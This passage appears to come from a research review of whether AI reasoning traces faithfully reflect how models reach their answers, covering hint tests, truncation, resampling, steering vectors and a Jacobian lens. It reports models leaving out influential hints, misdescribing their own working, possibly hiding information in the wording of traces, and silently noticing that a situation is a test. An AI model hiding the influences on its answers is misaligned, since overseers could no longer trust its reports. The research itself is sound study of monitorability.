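Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other. The program accepted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor said", even if the model then worked out the answer itself, while Claude judged whether the model relied on the hint. For the professor's opinion, the program gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. Young didn't check either method against human labels, so we can't tell which is more accurate. The panel also saw at most 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens, and some models typically wrote three or four times as much, so a trace that mentioned the hint late could have counted as unfaithful.

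R1's rate was 39% in the Anthropic study but 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests the rates differ because his hints were more explicit, Claude applied a broader standard, and R1 may have changed between the studies.

Models also acknowledge some kinds of hint more often than others. Claude judged that they acknowledged the unauthorised answer key 79.4% of the time but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Models may be more likely to mention information that looks improper than ordinary social pressure. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, tests with misleading hints overstate how often models disclose the ordinary information that helped them.

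A simple keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this gap as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the working anyway. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

All of these models date from March 2026 or earlier. Outside researchers can't easily run the same test on the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because the companies' APIs don't return the raw traces.

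### When a missing hint is only an omission

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to hint tests on the grounds that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. A model performs an enormous number of calculations for every token, and a few paragraphs can't report them all.

One study tested three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the hint test classed at least 80% of their traces as unfaithful. When the researchers replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. The models had evidently used some of the traces that failed the hint test.

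The researchers also sampled many responses to each question, to see whether a hint missing from one trace would appear in another. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for a Gemma model but below 50% for two Llama models. For hints in metadata or visual markers, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance of a mention.

This standard is generous, because a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its traces has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A student or developer usually reads one trace, and so would usually see no mention of the professor.

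Zaman and Srivastava also found that even when a trace didn't mention the hint, part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the trace. In the coat problem, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write a slightly different sum, which then leads to £50. The written sum would influence the answer, but the trace would still be a misleading explanation because a reader wouldn't know why the model chose that sum.

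### Cutting the trace and planting mistakes

Researchers can test more directly whether the trace influences the answer by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter assistant at Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The assistant's traces averaged four sentences.

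In one test, researchers cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the assistant to answer immediately. In another, they had a model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the assistant continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The assistant originally multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

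The scores in this table would be 0 if no cut or mistake changed the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the trace.

| Questions | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
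| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the easy science questions, the assistant would nearly always have given the same answer without the trace. On algebra, the trace changed more than 60% of the answers. On the logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but accuracy barely improved, which shows that a trace can influence answers without making them much more accurate.

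Two further tests ruled out some less obvious explanations. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so the assistant wasn't merely benefiting from extra tokens in which to compute. Rewording the trace left performance about the same, so the useful information was probably in its meaning, not in a code hidden in the phrasing. Later models can behave differently, since Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained with filler tokens learned to use them.

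An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its working on the square root of 144. The model may never have used the step, or it may have used it the first time and reached 12 by another route when it was missing. Reasoning models may also correct a planted mistake, in which case the answer stays the same because the model read the text closely.

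These scores also describe whole sets of questions. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts the tests to score single responses, which is closer to what someone reading one trace wants.

### Resampling one sentence

Edited traces can look unlike anything the model would write, which may itself affect the answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by having the model write the replacement text. To measure how much one sentence matters, they:

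1. cut the trace just before the sentence;
2. have the model continue 100 times, writing a new sentence and everything after it;
3. keep the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original;
4. compare their final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence.

The measure of importance is the distance between the two sets of answers:

```
importance = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )
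```

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the original sentence, q(a) is the share with it, and the sum covers every answer. Suppose the sentence is "The further discount applies to the reduced price." Without it, the model answers £54 half the time and £52 half the time. With it, the model answers £54 90% of the time and £52 10% of the time. The importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A sentence that didn't change these shares would score 0.

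Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The traces came from ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that announced a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that carried out calculations. When the researchers instead stopped the trace and made the model answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most. That older method shows when a number appears, but an earlier plan may already have determined it.

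In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first proposed 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the correct answer is 19. The chance of a correct answer fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then jumped at the thirteenth, where the model started converting the number to decimal. Asking the model for an immediate answer at that point gave no sign that this sentence mattered.

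This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that reflection rarely changes the answer, but the two studies measured different parts of the trace. Kang and colleagues examined the text after the first candidate answer, and many of their problems were easy. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model often got wrong and left out sentences written after the answer had settled.

Resampling gives the cleanest evidence of a sentence's influence because the model and the preceding text stay the same. But it takes a lot of compute, since the average trace in this study has 144 sentences and could need 14,400 continuations. The researchers acknowledge that the method can also underestimate a sentence's influence when the model would have reached the same conclusion another way. It can show that a sentence changed the answer, but not what the model computed while writing it.

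### Steering internal activations

To learn how a model works internally, researchers have to examine or change its activations. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for activation patterns behind behaviors such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples.

They collected traces on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the sentences that showed each habit. For backtracking, they averaged the model's activations around the labeled sentences and subtracted their average over all the traces. The difference is a steering vector, a list of numbers they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model wrote. They made this change at the layer (one of the successive stages in which a model processes each token) that they estimated had the most effect.

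Adding the vector made the models backtrack more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. This held across models of three sizes, and similar vectors worked for other habits. Zhu and colleagues got similar results when they strengthened and weakened a pattern associated with "wait".

These experiments show that something inside the model controls a habit visible in its text. The researchers measured how much uncertainty the models expressed, but not whether the models were less likely to be right when they expressed it, so a vector that makes a model write "I'm not sure" may control only the phrase. Showing how the model worked out the coat's price would take more specific evidence. A researcher would have to find where the model represents the £8 discount, change it to £6 without touching the text, and see the later steps change to match.

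### Concepts a model could put into words

The Jacobian lens, a method from July 2026, comes closer to comparing a trace with what happens inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it writes them. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that shows how a small change in each input to a calculation would affect each output.

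For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the activations at the final layer, for the current token and later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 varied passages to get one table, J. They could then read the activations h at any point:

```
word scores = softmax( W × normalise( J × h ) )
```

W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token. Normalise puts the numbers on a standard scale, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The highest-scoring words are the ones those activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point.

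In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the count, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The lens also showed that models had detected a bug in a program or a suspicious search result before they wrote anything about it. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens although the output didn't mention that the situation might be a test.

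The researchers also changed these internal concepts to see the effect. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked this whole set of concepts, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is evidence about how the model reasons, because its reasoning changed when the concepts did.

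Models hold intermediate ideas that words can express, so a trace could report them, but models also reason with ideas of this kind that they never write down. The paper describes the lens as approximate. It can only pick out concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. Most of the model's processing also lies outside this set of concepts, so a trace that reported all of them would still leave much out.

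### The dispute over whether traces explain answers

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone is not enough to explain a model's answer and that researchers should verify the trace by other means. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, they estimated that 244 presented it as a way to interpret models. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars (17 of 27).

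Under one definition, a trace is faithful if its reasoning is sound, its steps actually led to the answer, and it discloses everything relevant that contributed to the answer. Requiring soundness seems too strict, because a faulty trace that accurately reports how a model went wrong is more useful to a developer than a sound one that leaves out the error.

The other two conditions are harder to meet. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives a triangle's longest side as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to find the perimeter without mentioning the mistake. The answer came from some computation that the text doesn't contain. They explain that a model works along many routes at once, while a text has to present one step after another and can describe at most one of those routes. They acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from small models.

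Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough memory of similar sums with more exact calculation, but when asked how it did so, it described the carrying method taught in schools. This shows that models can misdescribe their own working. It is less direct evidence about traces, because the model gave this explanation after answering, while a trace written before the answer can help produce it.

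The main reply is that on hard enough tasks the model has to use its trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that when a model thinks aloud, more of the relevant computation happens in words. METR, which evaluates AI models, took a similar position in a 2025 post titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this, since their model relied on its trace most for the algebra problems, where it did badly without one, and hardly at all for easy science. A current model could probably price the coat without writing anything, so its trace might play no part in its answer. That seems much less likely for a competition problem that the model can solve only after writing thousands of tokens.

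But a trace can be necessary for reaching an answer and still omit a cause of that answer. A model could need every line of its algebra, for example, yet have chosen its method because of a professor's hint that the trace never mentions. The reply therefore supports using traces to find the steps a model needed, but gives much less reason to trust them to show everything that influenced it. Young cites work showing that models can hide information in the wording of a trace, which would make even a necessary trace unreadable to people. Lanham and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by rewording traces and found no sign of it.

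Researchers also have to show that a task is too hard for the particular model, by measuring its accuracy on the same questions without a trace. That result can quickly become outdated. Lanham and colleagues found that on most tasks larger, more capable models relied less on their traces. If newer systems solve hard tasks with fewer written steps, as OpenAI's researchers reported in 2026, the reply will apply to fewer of the questions people ask.

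### Faithfulness can change during training

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) found that the relationship between a model's written reasoning and its answers can change during training. Comparisons between checkpoints usually assume that it stays the same. The researchers trained small models from scratch on invented facts, with tasks such as naming the tallest of three people or sorting them by height. Each model had to write out the relevant heights before its answer, so the researchers knew what a correct trace looked like.

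They measured what they call the unfaithfulness gap:

```
gap = share of correct final answers − share in which both the answer and the trace are correct
```

Early in training, the gap between answers and traces was close to zero because the models could get neither right. It opened when the models began to answer correctly while skipping or contradicting the steps in their traces, and closed later when the traces and answers agreed. On harder tasks the gap was larger and took longer to close, in training runs of up to 200,000 steps.

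The gap measures whether the trace was correct, not whether the model used it. If a model wrote a perfect trace and ignored it, the gap would still be zero. The models also had only 12 layers and had never learned ordinary language, so the three phases may not occur in the same form in a large reasoning model. Faithfulness does seem to vary in larger models, though. In Young's test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints more often than the older R1 (89.9% versus 74.8%). He also reports that in the Anthropic study, reinforcement learning improved faithfulness modestly and then stopped helping.

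Suppose an early checkpoint often wrongly takes 10% of £80 in its traces, and a later one doesn't. The later model may have learned to calculate successive discounts correctly, or both models may have calculated them correctly and only the later one learned to write a trace that matched. To tell which happened, researchers can compare final answers as well as traces, and run the same test at each checkpoint of how much the trace affects the answer. If cutting the trace changes 5% of answers at one checkpoint and 50% at another, the answers depend much more on the trace at the second, so a difference in the wording of the traces may not reflect a difference in how the models calculate.

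### A length result

Venhoff and colleagues compared five reasoning models, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, with five similar non-reasoning models. On 100 tasks, the reasoning models' responses averaged 27.6 sentences and the other models' responses averaged 14.4.

This is good evidence that the reasoning models wrote more on these tasks. The real difference may be larger, because the researchers limited the traces to 1,000 tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged 4,208 tokens on Bogdan and colleagues' difficult problems.

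The comparison didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show that longer responses are more likely to be correct. To test that, researchers would need to compare long and short responses by the same model to the same question. To test whether the extra text influences the answer, they would need to cut it. Kang and colleagues did something close to this with a different model. It became less accurate when they stopped it at its first answer, so some of the later text evidently affected some answers.

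None of this shows that the reasoning models think more deeply. Training formulas can make responses longer without making them better, and a longer response may just repeat itself. Showing greater depth would require a definition of depth inside the model, perhaps the number of intermediate results it computes and uses, and a way to measure it.

### An error pattern

Starting from the binary-digit problem, a developer might notice that the model often counts four binary digits for every base-16 digit, including leading zeros that shouldn't be counted. One trace is enough to show that this mistake can occur, but the developer has to find it in many traces to establish a pattern.

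To find out whether the shortcut predicts failure, the developer would compare how often traces with and without it end in a wrong answer. In Bogdan and colleagues' trace, the model was less likely to be right while it pursued 20 but later recovered, so the shortcut doesn't always lead to failure. Resampling shows that switching to decimal in the thirteenth sentence made the correct answer more likely in that trace. The developer would have to run the same test on other traces to show that the shortcut itself usually causes the wrong answers.

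Near the end of the trace, the model also writes that its first idea was wrong "because leading zeros are not counted". That correctly explains why 20 is the wrong answer, but it isn't evidence of why the model proposed 20. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's access to single earlier sentences and found that this explanation depended on the sentence where the model had decided to recheck its first idea. This links two sentences in the trace, but the origin of the first idea remains unknown.

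The developer can learn more about how the model reaches its answer by choosing questions carefully. The shortcut gives the wrong answer only when the first base-16 digit is between 1 and 7, because those digits have a leading zero in binary. For 99999 it correctly gives 20. If the model fails on numbers like 66666 and succeeds on numbers like 99999, its answers fit the shortcut, whatever its traces contain. Showing that it computes the answer that way would still require finding and changing the count inside the model.
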